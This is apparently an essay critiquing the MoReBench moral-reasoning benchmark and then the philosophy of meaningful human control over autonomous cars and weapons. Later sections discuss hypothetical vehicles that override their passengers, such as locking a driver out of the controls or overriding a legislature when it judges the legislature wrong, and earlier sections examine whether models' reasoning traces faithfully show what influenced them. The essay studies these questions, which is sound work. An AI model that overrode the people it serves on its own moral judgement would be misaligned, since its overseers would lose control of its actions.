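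Markers can avoid some of this by deciding in advance which points deserve credit and how much. They mark each answer against a rubric, in which each criterion is a single yes-or-no requirement with a weight. An answer that mentions the unease three times then earns no more than one that mentions it once, and mentioning the van earns nothing.

### How the MoReBench rubrics work

*MOREBENCH* applies this method to 1,000 moral scenarios, with 23,018 criteria in total. In 59 per cent of the scenarios, a model advises a person. In the rest, the model itself has to act, for example as a chess academy's AI tutor that pupils have come to depend on. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy took part, about two thirds of them with doctorates. For each scenario, one specialist wrote a rubric of 20 to 49 criteria and another reviewed it.

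The instructions address the counting problem by requiring reviewers to split any criterion that tests two things, and to merge or delete criteria that test the same thing. One published rubric shows how hard this is. In its scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to turn back and lose valuable medical research because a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. Four of the 20 criteria, worth 11 of the 51 total points (ignoring plus and minus signs), reward much the same insight, that the research conflicts with a colleague's safety. Another rewards noticing that Alex is the strongest climber, although the scenario describes Alex only as the most reliable.

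The specialists sorted their criteria into five dimensions. *Identifying* covers finding the relevant considerations, and *Clear Process* covers setting out the reasoning systematically. *Logical Process* covers how the considerations interact and which should take priority. *Helpful Outcome* covers whether the answer clarifies what the person could do, and *Harmless Outcome* covers whether it avoids illegal or harmful advice.

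Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, excluding zero. A weight of +3 means that an answer without the point is fundamentally flawed or incomplete, +2 marks an important point, and +1 marks a "nice-to-have" detail. Negative weights mark faults, up to actively harmful advice. Nearly half of all criteria have a weight of +2, a third have +3, and fewer than one in ten are negative.

These weights measure how much a point adds to an answer, not how much the consideration should count in the decision. A rubric for the cyclist case might give +3 for discussing the passenger's meeting, because an answer that ignored it would be incomplete, even though the meeting should count for little against anyone's safety. An answer that treated the meeting as decisive would also earn those three points, and only a separate criterion about priorities could penalize the mistake.

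### A score worked by hand

Suppose the rubric for the cyclist had just five criteria:

- **+3**: notes that following closely is making the cyclist uneasy
- **+3**: explains why the rule against crossing the line does or doesn't give way
- **+2**: considers what might be out of sight, such as a driveway behind the hedge
- **+1**: mentions the passenger's meeting
- **−3**: recommends overtaking without a wide gap

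The absolute values of the weights add up to 12. One model's answer includes the cyclist's unease, the passenger's lateness, and a recommendation that the car check for a driveway and then pass with plenty of room. It doesn't include why the rule is overridden. The answer earns 3 + 2 + 1 for the points it includes and 3 for avoiding the dangerous recommendation, for a total of 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent.

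The formula printed in *MOREBENCH* needs some interpretation before it gives this result. For each criterion, it multiplies the weight *p* by the sign of *p* and by a number *r*, which is either 1 or −1. It adds up these products and divides by the sum of the weights without their signs. Because a weight multiplied by its own sign is always positive, the formula reduces to:

score = sum of (*r* × |*p*|) ÷ sum of |*p*|

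If *r* = 1 meant that the answer meets the criterion, recommending a dangerous pass would add three points. The model's answer would score 0, and the same answer with a dangerous pass would score 0.5. So *r* = 1 has to mean that the answer did the desirable thing, either by meeting a positive criterion or by not meeting a negative one.

On that reading, the formula ranges from −1 to 1, and the answer above scores (9 − 3) ÷ 12 = 0.5. The accompanying text, however, describes a scale from 0 for the worst possible answer to 100 for the best. An appendix explains why negative criteria belong in the denominator but doesn't resolve the mismatch. Zhu and Lazar, who reuse the rule, describe it as credit earned divided by total weight, which gives 75 out of 100. Adding 1 to the printed formula's score and halving the result gives 0.75, which is the same score.

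The published results fit the scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's thinking traces satisfied between 52 and 68 per cent of the criteria in four dimensions and 85 per cent in the fifth, and its overall score was 61.3. The same performance would score only about 0.2 on the printed scale.

| Answer to the cyclist case | Credit out of 12 | Score out of 100 | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the unease, driveway and meeting; leaves a wide gap | 9 | 75 | 0.5 |
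| The same, but passes too close | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| Blank page | 3 | 25 | −0.5 |
| Only "squeeze past her" | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The researchers wanted the two worst answers to get different scores. HealthBench, an earlier benchmark for medical questions, divides by the positive weights only and raises negative results to zero, which can hide the difference between saying nothing and giving harmful advice. The drawback of separating them is that a blank answer gets 25. On the Himalayan rubric it would get about 12, because 6 of the 51 points are for avoiding bad advice.

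Adding up the credit also lets small points make up for large ones. By the definition of +3, the answer that never explains why the rule gives way is fundamentally flawed, yet it scores 75. On a longer rubric, three extra details worth +1 each would fully restore what it lost. (Weighted scores for a car's driving allow similar trades.)

### The model judge

The researchers tested models on 500 of the scenarios, which still meant checking more than 11,000 criteria per model. They therefore used a model judge, a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion. To choose the judge, they had three models answer 100 scenarios and two experts independently mark the answers. Each expert gave 7,176 verdicts, and for each pair of verdicts the researchers picked one at random and treated it as correct.

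The researchers compared judges by macro-F1, which averages how accurately a judge finds the criteria an answer meets and how accurately it finds those the answer fails. GPT-5 scored 77.5 in its weakest category and cost $156 to run. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 76.3 and cost $1.91, so they chose it.

Whether 76 is good depends on how well the experts agreed. Their overall macro-F1 with each other was only 74.9, slightly below the chosen judge's 77.2. The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.75 between the experts, and call the agreement excellent. That kappa is hard to reconcile with the macro-F1. If the two experts said yes equally often, a macro-F1 of 74.9 would mean a kappa of about 0.50, and they would disagree on roughly one criterion in four or five. The judge is probably about as reliable as a human marker,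 but human markers often disagree about whether a paragraph makes a given point.

The experts marked polished answers of about 500 words, while the benchmark's main results come from thinking traces. Traces are messier, and the judge may be less accurate on them.

Judges that make different kinds of error can also have the same agreement figure. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026) distinguishes judges that respond to different moral concerns than people do from judges that respond to the same concerns too strongly or too weakly. Similar errors could occur here. If a judge were a little too strict about everything, every model's score would fall but the ranking would stay mostly the same. A judge that repeatedly overlooked remarks about other road users would penalise the models that make them.

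### What the models scored

The researchers tested 14 models, all from 2025. The averages below are percentages of criteria satisfied, without weights.

| Dimension | Share of all criteria | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | 38.6 | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| Clear Process | 13.1 | 53.6 | 72.1 |
| Logical Process | 24.2 | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| Helpful Outcome | 16.1 | 50.1 | 73.0 |
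| Harmless Outcome | 7.9 | 81.1 | 85.1 |

The text of *MOREBENCH* gives lower averages for the traces than the table, including 41.5 per cent for Logical Process and 77.5 per cent for Harmless Outcome. The table's figures are the ones to use because they match the averages of the 14 individual results. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, also uses them in its summary.

The Harmless Outcome and Logical Process scores aren't really comparable, so they don't by themselves show that models have learned to be harmless but not to reason. Both Harmless Outcome criteria in the Himalayan rubric have negative weights, and an answer satisfies them by *not* recommending something, such as leaving Alex behind, so even an empty answer would satisfy them. To satisfy a Logical Process criterion, a model usually has to write down a particular thought.

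The trace scores are also less reliable for models whose companies publish only summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces, the lowest result, and 74.3 on its final answers, which is above average. Its published trace for the chess academy consists largely of statements that the model is analysing stakeholders or refining a framework. The researchers mark it down for never connecting the pupils' dependence on the tutor with worse results in tournaments. It seems at least as likely that the summary left out the connection as that the model failed to make it.

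Bigger models didn't do better. In the Qwen3 family, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 70.3 on its traces and the 235-billion-parameter model scored 69.8. GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5. Trace scores also barely correlated with results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The researchers suggest that large models do more of their reasoning internally, while small ones need to write the steps down. If so, the benchmark partly measures how explicitly a model reasons, and as *Notes on MoReBench* points out, it will become less informative about models' reasoning as they write less of it down.

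The main rubrics are meant to be neutral between moral theories. For a separate set of 150 scenarios, specialists wrote rubrics that each follow one of five theories, and the researchers told the models which theory to use. Traces scored highest on Kantian ethics (65.9) and utilitarianism (64.8), and lowest on David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7), which derives moral rules from what self-interested bargainers would agree to. The researchers think the difference may reflect how often each theory appears in academic writing, or be a side effect of training on people's preferences.

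### Correcting for length

A longer text has more chances to meet a criterion, so the researchers also publish a second score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its texts in characters. They want to reward efficiency because, they argue, people often have to settle moral questions quickly too.

Correcting for trace length reverses much of the ranking. Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter version had the highest uncorrected trace score, 70.3, but its traces averaged 3,691 characters, so its score falls to 19.0. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50.9 with traces averaging 1,272 characters, and its corrected score of 40.0 is the highest.

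The correction is far too strong. It would be right only if scores rose in proportion to length, but most texts make their main points early. A model that always answered "Wait." and scored 25 out of 100 for recommending nothing dangerous would have a corrected score of 5,000. When a company publishes only a summary of its model's reasoning, the correction also rewards a short summary, however long the model reasoned. It would be fairer to give every model the same word limit and leave the scores uncorrected.

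### Traces, answers and the experts' own writing

If traces produce answers, one might expect models with good traces to write good answers. Across the 14 models, the correlation between trace scores and answer scores is 0.47 with the length correction, which is not statistically significant, and 0.21 without it. The researchers conclude that traces are moderately faithful.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that, because a model could write a thorough trace and a thorough answer that rested on different considerations. The correlation of 0.47 also depends heavily on two Claude models, which wrote by far the shortest answers and so scored well after the correction. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.09.

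An experiment in the appendix is better evidence. The researchers replaced models' traces with arguments written by experts. Models changed their original choice in 81 to 92 per cent of cases when the argument opposed it, and in fewer than 10 per cent when the argument supported it. So the text of a trace can change a model's decision. The experiment doesn't show that a model's own traces mention everything that influenced it. A sceptic might add that a model so easily swayed by the argument in its trace doesn't hold its own view very firmly.

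The experts' arguments came from a test of the rubrics. For 30 cases, six experts wrote one piece each at low, medium and high quality, each about 500 words long. Five others wrote high-quality pieces that reached the opposite conclusion. The first group's high-quality pieces averaged 0.53 and the opposing ones 0.55, an insignificant difference. This is a strength of the rubrics, because it suggests that a good argument for waiting behind the cyclist could score as well as a good one for crossing.

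In the same test, the rubrics could tell bad reasoning from good, but *Notes on MoReBench* reports that they had trouble separating medium quality from high. The experts' score of 0.53 is also strikingly low, given that they were trying to write well. If it means 53 out of 100, like the other published scores, the experts did about as well as the average model trace (55.0) and much worse than the average final answer (72.3). If it is on the printed scale from −1 to 1, it corresponds to 76.5, a little above the average final answer. The first reading is more likely, and if it is right, a score of 60 is not evidence that a model reasons worse than a philosopher.

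### Giving models the philosophers' task

Zhu and Lazar reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They object that the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and a good essay needn't mention everything on a checklist. So they had models write lists under the same instructions. Across 100 cases, the three leading models' lists captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' content by weight, as scored by the benchmark's judge.

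Four much smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, captured between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B's 86.2 was higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6. But in open-ended answers to the same cases, the small models scored only 53.5 to 58.4, while the large ones scored 68.2 to 71.9.

Every model scores between 81 and 89. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have ample moral knowledge, but the test may be too easy. A criterion such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" fits almost any dilemma, and a lenient judge could match it to many specific points. A cruder comparison, by similarity of wording, found no close match for 46.5 per cent of the philosophers' points across all 500 cases. It misses paraphrases and so understates the overlap, but the gap between the two results is large. One could check the judge by giving it a list that a model had written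 for a different dilemma. If the judge matched half the points about a cyclist to the list for the Himalayan climb, a score of 85 per cent would be much weaker evidence of moral knowledge.

### Considerations that only one side mentions

Zhu and Lazar also looked for what each side had missed. They told GPT-5.4 to imagine two assessors marking the same answer with different rubrics. A criterion counted as unique if a check of the wording found no close match in the other rubric and nothing there picked out the same feature of the answer, in a similar context, for a related reason and purpose, and with the same things at stake.

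Across 11 models and 100 cases, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in a philosopher's, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. The researchers had chosen the cases in which the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, so the ratio might well be higher in other cases. The 5,748 points include repeats, since several models could contribute the same one. A philosopher's point could also count again for each model that missed it. In a typical comparison, the model had about five unique points and the philosopher about two.

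Some of the models' points clearly matter. In one case, a journalist who has long been a fan of a band must decide whether to write an admiring anniversary piece after allegations against its singer. GPT-5.4's rubric included a point missing from the philosopher's, that being a fan might bias the journalist, but left out the philosopher's point that the other band members might be blameless.

Many of the models' other points concern how to present an analysis. A language model sorted the points and put 2,559 of the models' 5,748 under "practical wisdom or framing", which includes connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and describing the dilemma in a balanced way. These can improve an essay, but they aren't moral considerations in the way the cyclist's unease is. The ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.6 without this category, and to about 1.4 without the points about uncertainty and the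 limits of one's perspective. The philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits, 917 to 878. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that critics may not accept all the models' extra points as substantive.

List length matters too. GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio, at 4.44, but in another sample of 100 cases it wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with the philosophers' 23. It also judged which points were unique. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote lists about as long as the philosophers' and had a ratio of 1.63, which is still in the models' favour.

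### Rewriting the rubrics

In the reanalysis, Zhu and Lazar also tried to explain why answers score only about 70. They found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point. The same answers met the models' versions 89.4 per cent of the time and the philosophers' versions 81.4 per cent of the time. In one pair about keeping a German shepherd at college, the philosopher's version required an answer to assess "honestly" whether a small room was suitable and humane, while the model's required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether life on campus would suit the dog. The judge decided that one answer met the model's version but not the philosopher's.

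The researchers then applied the benchmark's rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria and proposed new wording for those that broke the rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 5,043 criteria, or 44 per cent. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained 16.8 to 20.8 points.

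Some of the original criteria are oddly narrow. In a case about a person reluctant to take medication, one criterion requires the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with an unclear path forward, which many good answers would omit. But the rewriting sometimes replaced a consideration instead of stating it more generally. Another criterion in the same case concerned the bad precedent of making a habit of ignoring the therapist's advice. The new version drops the point about precedent and rewards addressing the importance of the therapist's recommendation while also considering the person's reasons for hesitating. This combines two requirements in one criterion, which the benchmark's rules forbid.

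The scores suggest that the rewriting went too far. In a closer check of five models, the three large ones satisfied about 87 per cent of the criteria that had needed no changes. They satisfied 58.5 per cent of the faulty criteria before rewriting and 96.3 per cent afterwards. Repaired criteria should be about as hard to satisfy as sound ones, but these were easier. After rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 89.0, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

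People also did not decide which criteria were too narrow. When Zhu and Lazar had three models apply the rule to another sample, all three rejected 23.8 per cent of the philosophers' criteria and 5.8 per cent of the models' criteria. This difference supports the claim that the philosophers' criteria are narrower, though 23.8 per cent is well below 44 per cent. The three models may also share a bias towards the general phrasing that models tend to produce.

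Neither side is suspicious enough of the rule. "Notices that the gap in the hedge may be a driveway" is a narrow criterion that many otherwise good answers would fail. A reviewer could easily generalise it to "considers the safety of other road users", which nearly every answer would satisfy. The rewritten rubric would then give full marks to a model that sends the car across the line in front of a driveway. A rubric should include a criterion if ignoring it makes an answer worse, regardless of how many answers include it. This standard allows reviewers to remove the criterion about the therapist's unclear path but requires them to keep the one about the driveway.

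### What fair scores of number and quality would need

A fair score for *number* would have to draw on more than one person's list, since the philosophers and the models each found points the other had missed. Several people and several models could list considerations for the same case, with the same limit on length, and human reviewers could merge duplicates by a stated rule. Advice about presentation would go in a separate list. The score would report two shares: the share of the pooled considerations that an answer mentions, and the share of the answer's own points that are true and relevant. Padding would lower the second share. A blank page and an answer to a different dilemma should both score close to zero.

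*Quality* requires criteria about how the considerations bear on one another. In the cyclist case, the most useful criteria would ask for an explanation of why the rule against crossing the line is overridden, if it is, and what would change the verdict. Some criteria would have to depend on what the answer recommends. An answer that recommends crossing should explain what overrides the rule, and one that recommends waiting should explain why the cyclist can reasonably put up with the car behind her. Neither should lose marks for leaving out the other's argument. An answer that misses a critical point, such as the motorcycle, should have its total score capped, however many small details it includes.

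Both scores need a human comparison of the kind Zhu and Lazar call for, in which philosophers and models write the same sort of answer to the same case. They also need a check that the rubric can detect the difference it is supposed to measure. If an expert deliberately writes a good justification and a mediocre one for the same manoeuvre and both score about the same, the rubric can't show which kind the car has given.

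## The tracking condition: responding to human moral reasons

A car that has no moral reasons of its own, and can't defend its actions, might still do what people have moral reason to want. It could hold back when a motorcycle approaches and leave the rider a wide gap, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without feeling cold. If that is enough, whether we may let the car drive depends on how its behaviour is connected to the reasons of the people who design it, regulate it and ride in it, and on whether that connection leaves them responsible for what it does. Véliz's doubts about whether a machine can value anything would then not settle the question.

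The best-known account of that connection comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Their *tracking condition* requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. (A separate tracing condition requires that some person understand the system and answer for it.)

### A phrase from the weapons debate

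Critics of autonomous weapons mainly argued that the machines would be too crude to tell combatants from civilians, that letting a machine decide who dies was wrong in principle, and that when a machine killed the wrong people there might be a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody could fairly be held responsible. The campaign group Article 36 and others combined these worries into a demand for *meaningful human control* over lethal force. In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about a thousand researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond such control. Scholars and governments widely accepted the principle, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant.

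Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person "in the loop" who must approve each attack may still control very little, for example if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Like Roorda, they think control can be exercised at a distance, not only at the last moment, whereas some critics insist that a human must decide shortly before every attack. Roorda argued in 2016 that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep control through planning, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing procedures are enough.

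It seems right that someone distant from an action can have more control over it than someone close to it. Suppose a car asks its passenger to confirm each time it overtakes a cyclist, and the passenger, who can't see past a hedge, always taps "yes". The engineer who decided a year earlier how much clear road the car must detect before overtaking has much more control over what happens to the cyclist.

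### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the free-will debate for a theory of control. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. They held that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which means that the process leading to the action must be responsive to reasons and must be the agent's own. The ownership requirement rules out cases such as brainwashing, and it became the basis of the tracing condition.

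The case of someone with agoraphobia shows what responsiveness requires. He sees a person in the street who needs help and could rescue them without serious risk. He knows he should, but his phobia keeps him indoors. His behaviour comes from his own mind, yet the process that produces it hardly responds to reasons, so he isn't fully responsible for staying in.

On Fischer and Ravizza's view, responsiveness requires a process that would recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and act on them in at least some, so a responsive process can still sometimes fail. A driver who squeezes past a cyclist out of impatience ignores a good reason to wait, but she is still responsible because the same process would have led her to wait if, say, a police car had been behind her.

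Fischer and Ravizza had in mind processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. If a company sends out a car, the car's software is part of how the company acts on the road, just as the agoraphobic man's fear is part of how he acts. Software that can't respond to reasons therefore damages the company's control, as the fear damages his.

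### Nozick's test for knowledge

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, published in 1981. A justified belief can be true only by luck, so justified true belief, which philosophers had long taken to be knowledge, isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an example about tennis. Rain stops a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal while you are making coffee, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, which Federer won. You come back, watch him reach match point against Nadal, switch off the television and conclude that he has won this year's final. The match later resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and justified, but you didn't know that he had won.

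Nozick's explanation is that a person knows something only if four things hold:

1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

The tennis viewer fails the third test, because she would have believed in Federer's victory even if he had gone on to lose.

The "were" and "would" are essential. Suppose a car with no working sensors drives all day without meeting an oncoming vehicle. In the logician's ordinary sense of "if", the statement "if a vehicle approached, the car registered it" is true, because no vehicle approached. But the car *would* not have registered a vehicle if one had approached. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking unless it includes the situations that matter.

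### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require tracking of two things at once. The system must track the morally relevant facts, and it must also track the moral reasons of the relevant people and act on them. For the car behind the cyclist, this would mean roughly the following:

- If a vehicle were approaching in the opposite lane, the car would register it, and if none were, it wouldn't.
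- If the relevant people had moral reason to want the car to wait, it would wait, and if they had moral reason to want it to pass, it would pass.

A car could satisfy either requirement without the other. One car might detect every time the cyclist glances over her shoulder but not respond, because nobody connected that information to its planner. Another might respond to the right reasons but rely on false information, like the car that misclassified a swerve around a pothole as a sign of unease.

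The condition also covers changes in what people have reason to want. Suppose a country's legislature decides that drivers may cross a solid line to pass anyone cycling below 10 mph. The road looks the same, but a car that tracks the legislature's reasons would start overtaking slow cyclists it used to wait behind.

A system doesn't have to track moral reasons perfectly. One that works with probabilities can qualify, but someone has to set a threshold for how reliable it must be, and that threshold can vary with the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a care robot should be more responsive to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. They also want the responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, so a manufacturer can't simply claim it. The obvious way to demonstrate it is to change one thing and run the system again, as researchers do when they test faithfulness.

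Tracking a reason is in one way much easier than acting for one. The car needn't understand why frightening people is bad. It doesn't even need to represent the reason, because people can build the response into the road. If an automated vehicle can't deal safely with cyclists, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a separate lane might keep it under meaningful human control, because it would never encounter them.

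### The snow, the missile and the unlawful attack

Their simplest test case is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't. It had learned to detect snow rather than track wolves, so it would have answered "wolf" for a husky in the snow.

A car could easily go wrong in the same way. If most of the uneasy cyclists in its training data were on narrow roads, it might learn to treat a narrow road as the sign of unease. It might then drive well around most cyclists but fail to recognize the unease of a nervous beginner on a wide road.

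The naval case shows how an error about facts becomes an error about reasons. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a British ship's defence system during the Falklands War classified an Exocet missile fired by Argentina as friendly because Exocets were French and France was an ally. The example works even if the actual history is more complicated. The commanders wanted to shoot down missiles fired by the enemy, but the system responded to the make of missile. Before the war, a missile's make would have indicated whether an enemy had fired it, so the difference could have gone unnoticed.

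The unlawful attack is the most revealing case because the machine does what its user wants. A commander uses an autonomous weapon that she knows can't comply with the laws of war, and it gains her the military advantage she wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition, since it responds to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield she wants it to. It was under meaningful human control even though the attack was a crime. They conclude that such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

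It makes sense for a theory of *control* to imply this, since if control guaranteed good conduct, nobody could deliberately do wrong with a machine. But the verdict fits awkwardly with the definition, which requires a response to the *relevant moral reasons*. The chance of a military advantage may have been the commander's reason for attacking, but it's hard to see how it was a moral reason, and the weapon could not respond to the moral reasons against attacking.

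A better way to reach the same verdict is to treat the commander as part of the system. The system as a whole could then recognise the reasons against the attack, because she could. She would also have held back in other circumstances, perhaps if she had expected a court martial. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, this is ordinary wrongdoing by someone in control, like the impatient driver's close pass. The weapon alone doesn't track the moral reasons, but it doesn't have to, as long as a person who can respond to them decides when to use it.

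### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can sometimes ignore its operator and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the reasons of someone else, such as a designer or a legislator. They acknowledge that choosing whose reasons are relevant is a moral decision, so two people can accept the condition and still disagree about whether a given car meets it.

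For automated driving, they suggest that the car should always be able to comply with *all* the traffic rules set by public authority, and sometimes with some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not with an individual driver's own interpretation of either. Read strictly, this means that in the case of the solid line the car stays behind the cyclist, for an hour if necessary, even if the passenger thinks the rule is silly on an empty road. Several of the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed thought the car should overtake. They might say that the legislature's real reason is to prevent head-on collisions, and that a car tracking *that* reason would cross the line when the lane is clear. The tracking condition doesn't specify whether the car should track a rule or the purpose behind it, although the choice changes what the car does.

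### From distant reasons to near ones

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a *proximity scale*, according to how closely they influence what the system does. They draw on John Michon's work in traffic psychology, which separates planning a trip, choosing manoeuvres and operating the controls, and on Michael Bratman's distinction between intentions for now and plans for later. At the far end of the scale, they add the norms and values of whole societies.

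For the cyclist, the scale might look like this:

| Position | Reason | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant | Protect people on bicycles | Society |
| | Don't cross a solid line | Legislature |
| | Get to the meeting on time | Passenger |
| | Overtake this cyclist | Person in the driver's seat |
| Nearest | Steer across the line now | Person in the driver's seat |

Nearer reasons usually come later and are simpler, and they often serve the more distant ones. For example, a driver steers across the line to overtake, and overtakes to get to a meeting. Nearness depends only on a reason's position relative to other reasons, so "steer left" is still the nearest reason for an operator on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, even though the vehicle takes about 14 minutes to respond.

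Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to explain what was missing in a fatal 2016 crash, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The car tracked its driver's nearest reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car didn't respond to that intention. It didn't detect the lorry, and it didn't slow down and pull over when he ignored its requests to stay alert. A car with no automation would have responded to his steering and braking just as well. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people *more* control, if it makes the vehicle respond to their plans as well as their immediate actions.

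They also sketch a decision procedure with two rules:

1. Respond to a nearer reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that pass, respond to the nearest.

In one of their stories, Lucy is driving herself home through fog towards a wreck she can't see. Her intention to keep straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car swerves for her. In another, John comes across the same accident and wants to drive past. The car locks him out of the controls, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home. The car is still under human control in their sense, but John is not one of the humans in control.

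Suppose the person in the car behind the cyclist grabs the wheel to cross the line. Steering across, overtaking, and arriving on time (if that requires overtaking) all conflict with the traffic rule. The rule is then the nearest reason left, so the car stays in lane. But if someone points out that following so closely frightens the cyclist, and that sparing her this is part of protecting people on bicycles, the rule itself conflicts with a more distant reason. It fails the first test, and the car crosses. The procedure's answer therefore depends on whether the cyclist's unease is counted as part of protecting people on bicycles.

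A reason's distance on the scale doesn't determine its importance. A law against sounding the horn at night is more distant than a passenger's decision to sound it at a child who has run into the road, but nobody would want the car to follow the law in that case. It's also unclear where the cyclist belongs on the scale. She is uneasy now, but she has no controls, so her unease can influence the car only through laws or through sensors that designers chose to fit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that the scale doesn't set priorities. Their procedure is one example, which favours safety over individual freedom, and another could reverse that. Which reasons a car should track, they write, "remains a normative question". The scale is useful mainly as a checklist to remind engineers that a car can respond to every steering input and still fail to do what its driver wants.

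They also answer the worry that no machine will soon understand reasons well enough to sort them. The system includes people and roads, so the car doesn't have to understand every reason itself. A solid line, for example, already lets a car act on a road engineer's judgement about visibility without being able to make that judgement.

### What people want and what they have reason to want

The scale consists of intentions, plans and norms. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that these aren't the kind of reasons that meaningful human control requires. "The reasons of the relevant agents" could mean their motivating reasons or their normative ones. Earlier writers had mostly assumed something close to motivating reasons, but he argues for normative reasons.

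As with Othello, motivating and normative reasons differ when people make mistakes. If the passenger is hurrying to a nine o'clock meeting, unaware that it has moved to eleven, only a car that tracks his motivating reasons would weigh his hurry against the rule not to cross the solid line, because he has no normative reason to hurry.

Veluwenkamp's main argument draws on Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict who can't resist her craving acts on a motivating reason, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would be in control. She isn't, because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. So anyone who uses the theory of guidance control must also use normative reasons.

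This seems correct about Fischer and Ravizza, and it explains what was odd about the unlawful attack, in which the weapon tracked only the commander's motivating reasons. But on the normative reading, a car would satisfy the tracking condition if it responded flawlessly to what really matters morally and overrode everybody, including the legislature, whenever they were wrong. It would be strange to describe such a car as under *human* control.

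Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a similar worry with the example of a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he intends to lose his child's college fund. He has very strong reasons not to go, but Kozlovski thinks it looks wrong for the car to refuse. By contrast, he thinks it would be fine for a car to refuse a passenger who wanted to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. Veluwenkamp could reply that adults' freedom to choose where they go is itself a normative reason, and one that usually overrides a car's assessment of their plans. This would explain why the car should not refuse, but it would also mean that the car often has to do what its passenger wants *because* he wants it, so the two readings differ less in practice than they appear to.

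The motivating and normative readings still differ over what counts as a fault. Engineers can only build in what somebody believes to be a good reason, and that belief may be mistaken. A car that acts on a mistaken belief has worked correctly on the motivating reading but has failed on the normative one. The normative reading therefore requires someone to find out why the car failed and fix it, which seems the better attitude to take towards a machine that passes close to people.

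### Whether tracking shows who is responsible

Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns blame, and has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everybody, the tracking condition can't play that role.

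The account therefore conflicts with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral, such as classical utilitarianism. To illustrate the third premise, suppose the car brakes because the cyclist might be hurt. The risk of injury is a reason for the passenger, the programmer and the transport minister, so saying that the car responded to it doesn't identify whose reason it tracked.

The second premise has some support in the literature. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying whose reasons a system responds to helps determine who controls it. Ordinary people's judgements offer less support. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes an experiment in which 520 people read about a hospital's AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who died. When the system failed the tracking and tracing conditions, participants held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible,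 but their ratings of the nurse who operated it didn't change significantly. The shifts were small, accounting for about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation left unexplained by other factors in the experiment. Because the system was described as meeting either both conditions or neither, the experiment can't isolate the effect of tracking.

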